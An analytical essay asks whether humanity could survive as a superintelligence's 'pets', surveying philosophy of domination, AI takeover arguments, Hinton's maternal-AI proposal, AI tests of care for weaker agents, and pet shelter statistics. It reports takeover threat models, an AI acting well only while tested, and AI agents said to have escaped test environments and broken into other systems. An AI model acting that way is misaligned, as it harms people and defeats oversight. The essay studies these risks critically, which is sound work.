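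Other AIs might provide the check that humans could not. Rost suggests having several AIs check one another, though to avoid relying on a single system rather than to prevent domination. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vastly capable AIs called Minds look after a rich and comfortable human population. A reader of the newsletter thezvi commented that they thought of these humans as pets, perhaps beloved ones, who have no way of holding a Mind to account. Only other Minds can restrain it. Humans in that position are probably safer than they would be with one keeper, since several would have to turn against them at once, but they still depend on their keepers' goodwill.

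Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny object that almost any group of people could band together and interfere with someone, so Pettit's view implies that everyone is dominated all the time. If they are right, it is hard to see what a superintelligence would add to that domination. Pettit replies that people who might form a group are not yet an agent with power over anybody, and that we should worry about them forming one only to the extent that it is likely. Whether or not this reply works for crowds, it would not apply to a superintelligence, which would already be an agent and would know what it could do.

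Kolodny's own theory gives less reason to object to a kind keeper. He thinks people mainly object to being ranked as another person's inferior. As Pettit describes this view, unequal power makes someone an inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes its power, or the weaker party submits to it. A Torvald who was full of goodwill and regretted his legal power would therefore do Nora no wrong. Pettit considers this a flaw because it greatly weakens the case for changing the law that gives Torvald his power. Kolodny also holds that only individual, natural persons can be ranked in this way, which, taken literally, would exclude an AI. Anyone who finds the regretful Torvald harmless has grounds to reject Sparrow's argument at the outset.

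### Luck's reply

Luck does not take that way out. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humans in Pettit's sense and asks whether that would be bad. He restates Sparrow's main argument in four steps:

1. Humans should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should want no friendly superintelligence to exist.
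4. So they should want no friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third step rests on the further claims that anyone who wants to avoid domination should want nothing to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in human choices, and that even a friendly superintelligence could do so. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

To find out which, Luck replaces the machine with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. The argument doesn't depend on any particular religion, and requires only a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine. This God need never have intervened in the world, as long as he was able to.

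Sparrow's answers apply to God almost unchanged. God's goodness does not prevent domination, since even a benevolent dictator dominates people. God might consult people before sending a flood, but they could not remove him if they disagreed, and no one could look him in the eye as an equal. Someone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that there is no God, even if they believe there is one. Luck expects many people to find this unacceptable, especially those he calls "pro-theists", who want God to exist whether or not they think he does.

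The comparison also weakens one of Sparrow's doubts about building a safe machine. Sparrow questioned whether something incapable of certain desires could be an agent. Swinburne's God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, yet philosophers do not usually deny that he is an agent. Luck adds that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun. A machine that could not want to harm humans might therefore be an agent too. If so, a machine that leaves human freedom intact by Sparrow's own standard is at least a coherent idea, although his practical doubts about making one remain.

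Readers who have no wish for God to exist can accept the parallel conclusion, so Luck offers them another example. In it, an alien civilisation could interfere on Earth whenever it liked, but is so wise and benevolent that it would do so only when this was right. He thinks it would be suspect to hope that no such civilisation exists.

Perhaps people should not mind the existence of God or of powerful, benevolent aliens, but creating a similar power is different. Humans did not make God or the aliens, and wishing them away would change nothing. Some people would have to build a superintelligence, and by doing so they would put everyone else under its power. Sparrow's practical conclusion is about whether to build one. He could welcome a benevolent civilisation on a distant planet and still object to a company that built its equivalent on Earth.

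Luck rejects the argument's first premise. He describes two futures in which humans use a friendly superintelligence to transform their lives, become decadent and grow afraid of losing their luxuries. They decide to strike first at every alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligence. In the first future, their machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

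Luck thinks the second future is better overall, though not in the view of the humans whose plan fails. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free instead of maximally free, because they should not want to be so free that nothing can dominate them for the right reasons. The right keeper would give them as much freedom as possible while remaining able to step in. It would not act on every wrong, because interference itself does some harm. In Luck's example, it should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly.

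He finds a more familiar case of acceptable domination in raising children. In a 2021 article he quotes, Anca Gheaus argues that parents have some power to act against their children's interests and get away with it. Society could remove this power only by sacrificing things that matter more, including children's interest in good care and in intimacy with their parents. She still wants children to be raised in the way that dominates them least.

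Luck says that children are vulnerable in ways that may make benevolent domination permissible or even necessary, but he admits that this "is not the case for adults". In a footnote he mentions a possible argument that humans, too, are not mature enough to govern themselves and need a superintelligence to do it, but he does not make that argument. He uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

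### What Luck's examples establish

Luck's examples show that other goods can outweigh freedom, but not that losing freedom is harmless. Gheaus wants as little domination of children as possible, which makes sense only if domination is bad for them. Luck himself says that he would hopefully not begrudge the right superintelligence its existence "despite the loss of freedom that might result". At one point he makes a stronger claim, that people should object to domination only when it is wrongful. But domination that isn't wrongful can still involve a loss, just as a patient who rightly chooses an amputation to save her life still loses a leg.

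Pettit and Sparrow can both accept that other goods sometimes outweigh freedom. Pettit holds, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Just Freedom*, that freedom from domination is a matter of degree and not the only good. Sparrow allows that people might have to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. He and Luck therefore disagree mainly about what would outweigh freedom, and about how far anyone should trust a machine to judge.

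The planned attack on other civilisations is a poor guide to how much freedom people would give up. Pettit's basic liberties have to be ones that everyone can exercise together, so they could never include a right to exterminate one's neighbours. Police officers who answer to the law can stop a murderer without dominating everyone else. But Luck has a reason for wanting a power that humans cannot control, because in his story humanity as a whole has become corrupt and would have approved the attack. This is a difficulty for Sparrow, whose safeguard is that humans can overthrow whatever governs them. In Luck's first future, that safeguard would leave every other civilisation unprotected from humanity.

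Still, the example justifies only a narrow power. An owner can stop a dog from biting visitors with a lead or a muzzle, without the power to breed the dog, sell it or have it killed. The superintelligence in the second future could interfere in any human choice, including choices that harm nobody. A machine that could prevent interstellar war but had no control over people's homes, work or friendships would have served just as well.

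"Optimal" freedom is also a misleading name for what a restrained keeper would provide. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty. A superintelligence that seldom interfered would also give humans much latitude. To give them more freedom in Pettit's sense, it would have to surrender some of its power in a way it could not easily reverse. Luck notes that domination comes in degrees, so even a partial surrender would make humans somewhat freer, provided that a being that can defeat any restraint could be held to this one.

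People would also need to be able to recognise a keeper of the right kind, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) press this point in a two-page reply, *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*. They think that letting a superintelligence decide how much freedom people need is highly problematic if people understand how it works, and even more so if they do not. This problem does not arise for God in Luck's comparison, because Luck starts by describing God as perfectly good, whereas somebody would have to find out whether a machine was good.

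People might judge a governing AI by its results, as patients judge a surgeon whose techniques they cannot follow. Rost considers a defence of this kind, based on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. He thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy for a governing AI, but it requires that people can check the AI's record for themselves. A superintelligence could foresee which measures people would use and influence those measures. It might also change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it.

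*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that losing autonomy is a harm for which no reward can adequately compensate, and that it would turn humans into something more like slaves. Luck's two futures do not refute this, because the machine's intervention benefits the aliens, while the humans who lose their freedom receive no reward. But the claim is too strong if it covers every loss of control. Another reader of thezvi, replying to the comment about the Culture, observed that people give up some control over their lives all the time. Patients accept a general anaesthetic, and recruits sign up for years in the army. Patients and recruits get control back, however, whereas a kept human could not count on ever doing so. The claim is more plausible for a loss that is both total and permanent.

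### The happy pet and the dead human

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the risks of AI, made a simpler case for accepting life as a pet, arguing that nothing in human values clearly rules it out. Suppose people can build an AI that cares about them enough to keep them as pets, but do not know how to build one that cares more. The commenter concluded that a happy pet is better off than a dead human.

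The commenter supported the first claim with two theories of where values come from. If they come from evolution, it had no chance to prepare humans for AI keepers. The closest precedent was life under a much more powerful human, such as Genghis Khan, and people who rebelled against him were unlikely to leave many descendants. If values come from experience, most people were raised by powerful parents, and many remember it fondly. The commenter added that many people today do not live by their own strength, and their lives still have value.

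The last point is sound, and it counts against the view that a kept life would be worthless. The argument about evolution is weaker. People who obeyed Genghis Khan because rebellion meant death may have hated doing so, so their obedience is weak evidence of what they valued. A value also does not have to be inborn to count. People can come to care about governing themselves by reflecting on what happened to those who could not, as opponents of slavery did. Memories of being looked after by parents are mixed evidence, since most children want to make more of their own decisions as they grow up, and good parents let them.

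Even if the commenter is right about human values, the commenter compares life as a pet only with extinction. Most people would probably choose to be pets, and Sparrow could agree without changing his argument. He asks whether people should aim for such a life, or run risks to reach it, when they might instead have a future in which humans remain in control. A person can rank that future first, life as a pet second and extinction last, and nothing in the commenter's argument shows that life as a pet should rank above human control. The commenter leaves out human control, the best of the three, by assuming that nobody knows how to build an AI that would allow it.

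Passengers already in the air on Luck's hijacked plane would welcome a promise of safe release, but that promise would not have been a reason to board. Similarly, Wozniak's wish to be the family pet would be sensible if a superintelligence were already in charge and the only alternative were death, but it is not a reason to build one. People can still ask whether to build a superintelligence, because no one has built one yet.

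The commenter recognised that the earlier decision is different. An international treaty to stop work on superintelligence could be the right choice if it gave researchers time to learn how to build AIs that care more about humans, but not if it proved unworkable and made extinction more likely. To decide, people would need some idea of how likely each outcome is, including how likely a superintelligence that was not fully friendly would be to keep humans alive.

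## Whether a superintelligent AI would keep humans at all

Minsky said that people would be lucky if machines kept them as pets. How likely that is depends on why humans keep pets and whether an AI would have any similar reason to keep humans.

### Why humans keep pets

A leading explanation is that pets trigger responses that evolved for looking after children. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to care for a baby, and that animals with these features have much the same effect. The psychologist John Archer took the idea further in *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997), comparing pets to young cuckoos, which other birds feed as if they were their own chicks.

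Brain scans give this some support. Stoeckel and colleagues (2014) scanned 14 mothers while they looked at photographs of their own child and dog. Both sets of pictures activated several regions involved in emotion and reward, though one midbrain area responded only to the child. The sample was small, and every mother had chosen to live with a dog.

Other researchers point to the support that animals give their owners. In an experiment by Allen, Shykoff and Izzo (2001), 48 people with high blood pressure and stressful jobs all took the same drug, and half of them, chosen at random, also got a cat or dog. Six months later, mental stress raised blood pressure less in those with pets. That is evidence of a benefit, but people may keep animals for other reasons. The British dog owners in *Companions, Captives, Kin* spoke of happiness, affection and company.

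Status and fashion also matter, as Tuan thought. Ghirlanda, Acerbi and Herzog (2014) found that films starring a dog could raise the popularity of its breed for up to ten years. Fashion explains which dog people buy better than why they want one.

These explanations of why people keep pets are compatible, and all of them start from facts about humans, who raise helpless infants, get lonely and copy one another. Big eyes and round cheeks, for example, appeal to people because humans looked after babies long before they had pets. An AI has no such evolutionary history. Intelligence alone would not give it a similar motive, though it might pick one up from human writing, or its designers might manage to give it one.

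### What happened to horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that a superintelligence built with current methods would have no motive to keep humans. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* describes the simplest case, an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. Such an AI could use the energy stored in living things, and the sunlight they depend on, for its own purposes. It would also have a reason to remove humans, the only species known to be able to build a rival superintelligence.

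People often argue that AI would keep humans around because humans did not wipe out horses when cars replaced them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this argument in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The same fall in the human population would leave fewer than 1.7 billion of today's roughly 8.3 billion people. Some of the remaining horses still had uses in farm work, sport and entertainment, and others had owners who loved them.

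Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not survive by being useful, because a superintelligence could rearrange the same matter and energy into something that did any job better. People's survival would then depend on whether it cared about them. Even if it did, it might not keep many of them, just as people would have kept fewer real horses if they could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving.

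The horse example has limits as a forecast. Horses live for only a few decades, so their numbers could fall a long way because owners bred fewer of them. Yudkowsky and Soares do mention a huge rise in deaths, but for people already alive, a ban on having children would be very different from slaughter. The example is better evidence about motives, because it separates people who wanted a horse from people who wanted what horses provided and switched to cars.

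An AI that wanted something like a pet could also replace humans with something that suited it better. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, considers an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could make objects that are far more so. Even if its taste somehow required humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies with few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs likewise bred hens that laid faster and kept them in whatever conditions produced the most eggs for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to the AI company xAI's hope that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would find humans worth keeping.

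This is a strong argument against expecting humans to survive as a by-product of some other taste, but it applies less well to an AI that is attached to particular people. Someone who loves an old dog would not normally swap it for a healthier one of the same breed. But people choose a puppy before they are attached to it, when looks and fashion matter a lot. Attachment therefore protects existing pets much better than the next generation. An AI that was fond of everyone now alive might still prefer something else to their grandchildren.

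### Whether slight concern would be enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI would need only slight concern for humans to keep them alive. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, so even a faint preference for human survival could outweigh the gain. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many goals, including helping aliens and respecting gods they do not believe in.

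Spending on pets supports his point, at least for humans. Europeans spend roughly 200 million times his $100 on pet food alone each year. But people also poison ants they could spare at almost no expense. A low price makes a difference only if the stronger party already has some concern for the weaker one.

Christiano argues that an AI might well have some kindness towards humans. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. He sees no reason to think that the conditions that produced human kindness were unusually favourable. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for behaving kindly. But he finds one counterargument persuasive. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, which could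 remove its kindness if kindness hurt its performance in training.

He also does not think human survival is likely enough to rely on, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. Rival AIs might seize resources from humans to win a war with each other, and an AI too weak to be sure of victory might kill people to stop them resisting.

Soares replies that his post was about an indifferent AI, and that making an AI care even slightly would be almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving AIs the right goals. He does think it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But if it replaced people with an improved imitation, he would not count them as having survived. He suspects that humans would treat nature the same way. Given enough power, people who wanted to preserve the environment might also end the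 suffering of wild animals, and so change the environment profoundly.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, develops this reply. Suppose an AI slightly preferred that free people get what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber humans. Its other preferences could also distort how it looked after people. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and think even a small, happy human reserve is unlikely.

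Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound stranger than it is. Someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else or leave it alone. Humans could tell an AI that they did not want it to kill or replace them. An AI that cared even slightly about their wishes would have a reason to listen, whereas one that merely liked having humans around would not. Christiano's argument about the resources needed to spare humans therefore works for the first kind of AI but is less reassuring about the second, whose interest in humans is closer to an ordinary buyer's interest in having a dog.

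Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep and alter people rather than kill them. The two men have not settled how likely an AI is to care, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) still described the question as unresolved.

### Survival without control

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, is more hopeful about survival. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that if AI development continues on its present course, humans will probably survive and live well but permanently lose control of all but a small share of resources. They would never have enough matter or computing power to become the equals of the AIs in charge.

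Nesov compares how a superintelligence might treat humans with how humans treat animals. People who want to preserve a species mostly fail because it is expensive or hard to organise, and farm animals suffer because farmers extract something valuable from them. He argues that a mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to farm them and could protect them using few of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI would have no use for humans, but conclude that people would therefore have nothing to bargain with. Nesov differs from them because he assumes that the AI would already have a little goodwill.

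He acknowledges that his argument needs this assumption. He thinks training on human writing might be enough to give AIs the kind of concern people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that an AI can learn what people mean by "kindness" without adopting it as a goal. Training data can explain where a motive might come from, but it cannot show that an AI would act on that motive once it no longer needed human approval.

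One commenter on Nesov's post thinks the outcome he describes is fragile, because humans would die out if they were worth slightly less to the AIs and would get a real share of power if they were worth slightly more. Another repeats a comparison Yudkowsky has used: leaving Earth enough sunlight might take no larger a share of a superintelligence's resources than a few dollars take of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. Nesov answers that no billionaire could afford to meet every such request, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. This is a reasonable answer, since rich people do pay to preserve things they consider important. The commenter notes that Jeff Bezos recovered rocket engines from the Apollo 11 mission and gave them to the Smithsonian.

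A museum preserves engines without using them, so it is unclear what Nesov means by survival. He concedes that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, and he would say that "the future of humanity" had survived. For the people who had died, this would be the same as extinction, and Soares would presumably call the new population a facsimile.

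Another LessWrong commenter thinks the best result anyone can expect from building superintelligence is that humans live as "house pets". The commenter guesses, without any calculation, that the chance of avoiding doom is about one in six, nearly all of it from the pet outcome, and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence. The commenter also observes that dogs have almost no control over their relationship with humans, so even the pet outcome would depend on the AI's choice.

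People could also become dependent on AI without any machine deciding to keep them. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* considers the domestication of humans far more plausible than their extinction. It compares AI to motorways, which destroyed some neighbourhoods and are now hard to remove because so many people rely on them. In a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) describes wolves that lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps, and whose descendants became dogs without anyone forcing them. This describes well how people might come to rely on a helpful system, but it is little help in predicting what would happen afterwards. AI companies have a reason to keep people comfortable only while they need customers, and a superintelligence in control of its own supplies would not need any.

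### Hinton's proposal for a maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build into AI the parental instincts that pets seem to bring out in their owners. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any sufficiently clever AI pursuing goals would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He said humans would fail if they tried to dominate it, so companies should give it "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

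Hinton was still making the case a year later, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes him as saying that people will not keep control of such systems simply by outthinking them. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton said at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that a maternal AI might stay maternal even if it could rewrite its own code. He compared it to a mother whose baby is crying. She may want to sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows that the baby would suffer.

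The reasoning is sound for an AI that already cares about people in the right way, since removing its care would defeat its own aims. For the same reason, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare would also keep that idea. Developers would therefore have to get the instinct right before the AI became powerful enough to protect it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first. Hinton described the proposal as "the best I can do here, so far" at a conference in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*.

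People cannot count on an AI to feel a bond with them unprompted. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists eight moral principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold. He has high confidence that it would put its own needs above those of humans, but low confidence that it would favour its makers as family, because care for relatives may come from biology. He says that no empirical evidence supports the list, so his ratings are only meant to invite debate.

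A mother would be a better keeper than a pet owner. People usually get a dog because they want one, and can give it away if it disappoints them. A mother's care is supposed to serve the child, and Healey and Pepper distinguish a parent's authority from an owner's in the same way. She does not normally choose her baby for its looks, and a substitute would not console her for losing it. Maternal care would thus address the problem of the artificial horse, which ordinary fondness for pets does not solve.

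Good mothers raise children who eventually stop needing them, but the humans in Hinton's analogy would never catch up with their AI mother. According to one of his slides in Toronto, she should want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". His claim that the baby controls the mother is misleading. A baby's cry can make her come, but she decides whether it gets milk or medicine, and the cry works only because she cares. A dog that whines at the door has the same kind of influence. Sparrow's objection to a friendly master would also apply to the mother.

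The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's picture at the same Las Vegas conference, saying that nobody should have to give up their dignity, according to My Big Plunge's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns*. She wants AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, preferred partnership between humans and AIs to forcing values into the AIs. Many people would like either relationship better than Hinton's, but if he is right that humans cannot keep control, a partnership would also last only as long as the AIs kept to it.

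### Testing how an AI treats weaker agents

Researchers could look for evidence by giving an AI power over something weaker and watching what it does. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" based on how humans treat animals. A shepherd looks after the flock but sometimes kills members of it. The test checks whether an AI cares for weaker agents, controls them, uses them for its own ends, and gives a moral justification for what it does.

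The paper's example is a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The main robot is rewarded only for how well the household runs, and it has no rules for how to treat the other three. It could free the cleaner when it gets stuck, or leave the pet without power to save energy. Researchers would look at whether it helped when it gained nothing from helping, whether it shut the pet out of rooms for no reason, and how it explained its choices.

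The formal version gives the AI four scores between 0 and 1:

- *I*, how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- *C*, how far it controls their actions
- *K*, how much care it gives without direct benefit to itself
- *P*, how much priority it gives to preserving itself

To pass, the AI must reach a threshold on each score. The thresholds for *I*, *C* and *P* are well above 0.5, while the one for *K* lies between two limits, α and β. The paper does not give values for these limits or explain how to calculate the scores from behaviour. Among the scores, self-preservation replaces moral justification, which was one of the original four behaviours.

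A pass would therefore be alarming. An AI that cared for weaker agents without controlling or using them would fail. The formula rewards an AI for behaving as humans do towards animals, including the ones they eat, so it cannot ensure what Bouneffouf and colleagues claim, that an AI that passes would recognise the danger of domesticating humans and avoid it. The test would be more useful as four separate measurements with no pass mark. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment.

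On a narrower question, Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test whether existing AI assistants support their users' control over their own lives, for example by leaving important decisions to them and not manipulating their values. They found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. An assistant can evidently respect people's choices in one way but not another, which a single score for kindness would not show.

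Experiments of this kind can show whether a model overrides a weaker party for that party's own good, and whether a change in training makes it do so less often. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because companies can retrain today's assistants and users can end the conversation. Hinton also warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. A model might treat a simulated pet gently because it detects that people are watching, and a superintelligence with full control would no longer have that reason to be gentle.

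## Whether a keeper's care lasts: relinquishment, shelters and euthanasia

Pet owners have almost complete control over their animals, and few outsiders see how they use it. Shelter workers see what happens when owners give up their pets, and their records, together with surveys of owners, help test whether affection still protects an animal once keeping it becomes hard or expensive.

### How many animals American shelters kill

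In 2025, American shelters and rescue groups took in about 5.8 million dogs and cats, and people adopted 4.2 million, according to *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* from the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA). Shelters euthanised about 320,000 dogs and 277,000 cats. These estimates come from Shelter Animals Count, a national database that the ASPCA acquired that year. Shelters call almost any killing they carry out "euthanasia", even if the animal is not incurably ill.

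The two figures add up to 597,000, just over a tenth of the animals taken in. The ASPCA gives a lower rate, 8%, but doesn't show its calculation. It presumably divided by a larger total.

This does not mean that a pet has a one-in-ten chance of dying in a shelter, because 59% of the animals that came in were strays and only 30% were given up by their owners. Some strays had never had an owner, and others were lost pets. Shelters returned 542,000 dogs to their owners that year.

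*Goodbye to a Good Friend* (Weiss, Gramann and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates of 77.8 million dogs and 85.8 million cats in American homes in 2014. If the number has not changed much, shelters killed at most about one pet in 270 in 2025. That figure assumes that every animal they killed had been somebody's pet. If only surrendered animals count, and shelters killed them at the same rate as the rest, the figure is nearer one in 900. Neither estimate includes pets that private vets killed at an owner's request.

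Best Friends Animal Society, which campaigns for "no-kill" shelters, reports far fewer deaths. According to its *2025 National Shelter Data Report*, shelters killed 396,000 dogs and cats. The report covers nearly 4,000 shelters, which took in 4.7 million animals, whereas Shelter Animals Count also includes many rescue groups and covered 13,527 organisations in its *2024 Annual Analysis*.

The more important difference is that Best Friends counts only the deaths that keep a shelter from saving 90% of the animals it takes in, the level at which it calls a shelter no-kill. If a shelter takes in 1,000 animals and saves 850, Best Friends adds 50 deaths to its total, not 150. If the shelter saves 920, Best Friends adds none, although 80 animals did not survive. *New Data Shows Sharpest Drop in U.S. Animal Shelter Deaths Since 2020* defends the allowance by saying that typically no more than 10%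 of animals have medical or behavioural problems too severe for rehoming. That may be true on average, but a shelter whose animals were all healthy could kill 10% of them and still qualify as no-kill.

Best Friends also reports that shelters saved 82.5% of the animals they took in, which implies that they failed to save roughly 820,000. This is closer to the 757,000 "non-live outcomes" in the ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026), which appear to include animals that died in care as well as those that staff killed. The two organisations therefore disagree more about which deaths to put in the headline than about how many animals died.

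### The fall since the 1970s

Shelters used to kill far more animals. The Humane Society of the United States estimated that they killed 13.5 million dogs and cats in 1973, equal to about a fifth of the country's pets (Rowan and Kartal, 2018, *Dog Population & Dog Sheltering Trends in the United States of America*). At that time, most shelters killed more than 90% of the animals they received. The 2025 figure is about 96% lower than the 1973 estimate. The early numbers came from patchy surveys, but records from individual shelters and states also show a large fall.

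Rowan and Kartal attribute most of the fall in shelter euthanasia before 2010 to a drop in the number of animals entering shelters. They think neutering, higher licence fees for unneutered pets, and owners no longer letting their dogs roam all contributed to that drop. About a quarter of American dogs were on the streets in the early 1970s, and very few are now. Adoption became important later, though between 2009 and 2017 the share of shelter dogs killed fell about four times as much as the share adopted rose. Rowan and Kartal present these causes only as likely, because nobody ran controlled studies at the time.

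They also think that people grew closer to their dogs. In one series of polls, the proportion of owners who regarded their pets as family rose from 88% in 2007 to 95% in 2015, but most of the fall in shelter deaths happened before 2007. Between 1975 and 2000, annual shelter deaths fell by millions, while pets' share of consumer spending did not grow. Affection may have increased in ways that spending does not capture, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the fall. Pets became safer largely because owners controlled them more closely, so that fewer unwanted animals were born and fewer wandered off.

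The number of dogs handled by local authorities in the United Kingdom fell from more than 120,000 in 2000 to 35,000 in 2023, according to *Increased Intake and Use of Euthanasia in Dog Shelters in the UK*, but admissions and the use of euthanasia both rose after 2021. A British authority must keep a stray for seven days so its owner can reclaim it. After that, it may find the dog a home, pass it to a rehoming group or have it killed.

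### Why owners give up their pets

Researchers have studied relinquishment, in which an owner gives up a pet to a shelter or rescue group, to try to find out whether owners stopped caring about their pets or could no longer look after them. Shelter totals cannot show which of these happened.

Jensen, Sandøe and Nielsen (2020), in *Owner-Related Reasons Matter more than Behavioural Problems*, classified 5,959 reasons for giving up a dog or cat, using 22 years of records from a large shelter in Aarhus, Denmark. The owner's poor health accounted for 31%, the animal's behaviour for 24%, housing for 23% and lack of time for 10%. Another 11% came under "lack of interest", the category closest to a loss of affection. That figure overstates how often owners lost affection, because it includes surplus puppies and kittens from litters bred at home.

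Kisley, Chung and Levitt (2024), in *Investigating the Reasons behind Companion Animal Relinquishment*, drew a random sample of 2,836 records from a Colorado shelter organisation, covering 2018 to 2023. Four trained readers sorted each owner's explanation for giving up an animal into a category. The animal's behaviour was the most common reason, at 28%, followed by housing or moving (18%), being unable to care for the animal (16%), too many pets (10%), money (6%) and allergies (5%). The proportion of owners who said they could not provide care rose from 11% in 2019 to 20% in 2023. Most of these owners lacked time or energy.

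In both studies, behaviour was a much more common reason for returning an animal adopted from the shelter than for giving one up for the first time. In Colorado it accounted for 59% of returns but 22% of first relinquishments. Some of the returned animals probably had problems before they were adopted, and many adopters may have had little time to become attached. Affection seems to protect an animal less at the start, when the owner is still deciding whether it suits the household.

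Owners' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives. Staff at the Danish shelter often doubted what owners told them, and an owner who is ashamed of failing to train a dog may blame an allergy. The reasons can also be hard to separate. Jensen and colleagues give the example of someone who gives up a pet because of a move, but who never looked for a home that allowed pets because the animal was hard to house-train. Kisley and colleagues recorded only the first reason an owner mentioned, so if an owner said that her dog was too energetic and then that she was very busy, they counted it as a behaviour problem.

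Shelter records also miss owners who find their pets a new home themselves. To reach them, Weiss and colleagues surveyed American homes by telephone in 2014 and found that 6% of current and former owners had rehomed a dog or cat in the previous five years. Among the 590 in the main analysis, 37% had given the animal to a friend or relative, 36% had taken it to a shelter, 14% had taken it to a vet, 11% had given it to a stranger and 1% had set it free. *Companion animal adoption and relinquishment during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that, of 21 owners who had given up a pet, 14 passed it to a new owner and only three used a shelter.

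Many rehomed pets therefore never appear in shelter statistics, and a good number go to someone the owner knows. The animals that reach shelters are often harder to place. In the telephone survey, owners with housing or family problems tended to give their pets to friends and relatives, while owners of aggressive pets were more likely to use a shelter.

Owners with household incomes of $50,000 or less were more likely than richer owners to give up a pet because of cost or housing, and less likely to do so because of the pet itself. Asked what might have helped them keep the animal, 40% of the poorer group chose free or cheap veterinary care and 33% chose access to housing that allowed pets. Poorer owners probably don't love their animals less, but a vet's bill or a landlord's rule that would only annoy a richer owner can force a poorer one to give up the pet.

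These studies suggest that owners often still feel affection for a pet after deciding to give it up. Knowing that the owner is heartbroken may comfort other people, but the dog still loses its home.

### How much depends on where an animal lands

What happens to a relinquished pet depends heavily on the local shelter. According to Rowan and Kartal, shelters killed 0.26 dogs per 1,000 residents in New Hampshire in 2012 and 6.45 in North Carolina in 2013. They found similar gaps within California, where coastal counties had much lower rates than inland ones. Coastal counties tend to be richer, but Rowan and Kartal do not claim to know whether that is the reason.

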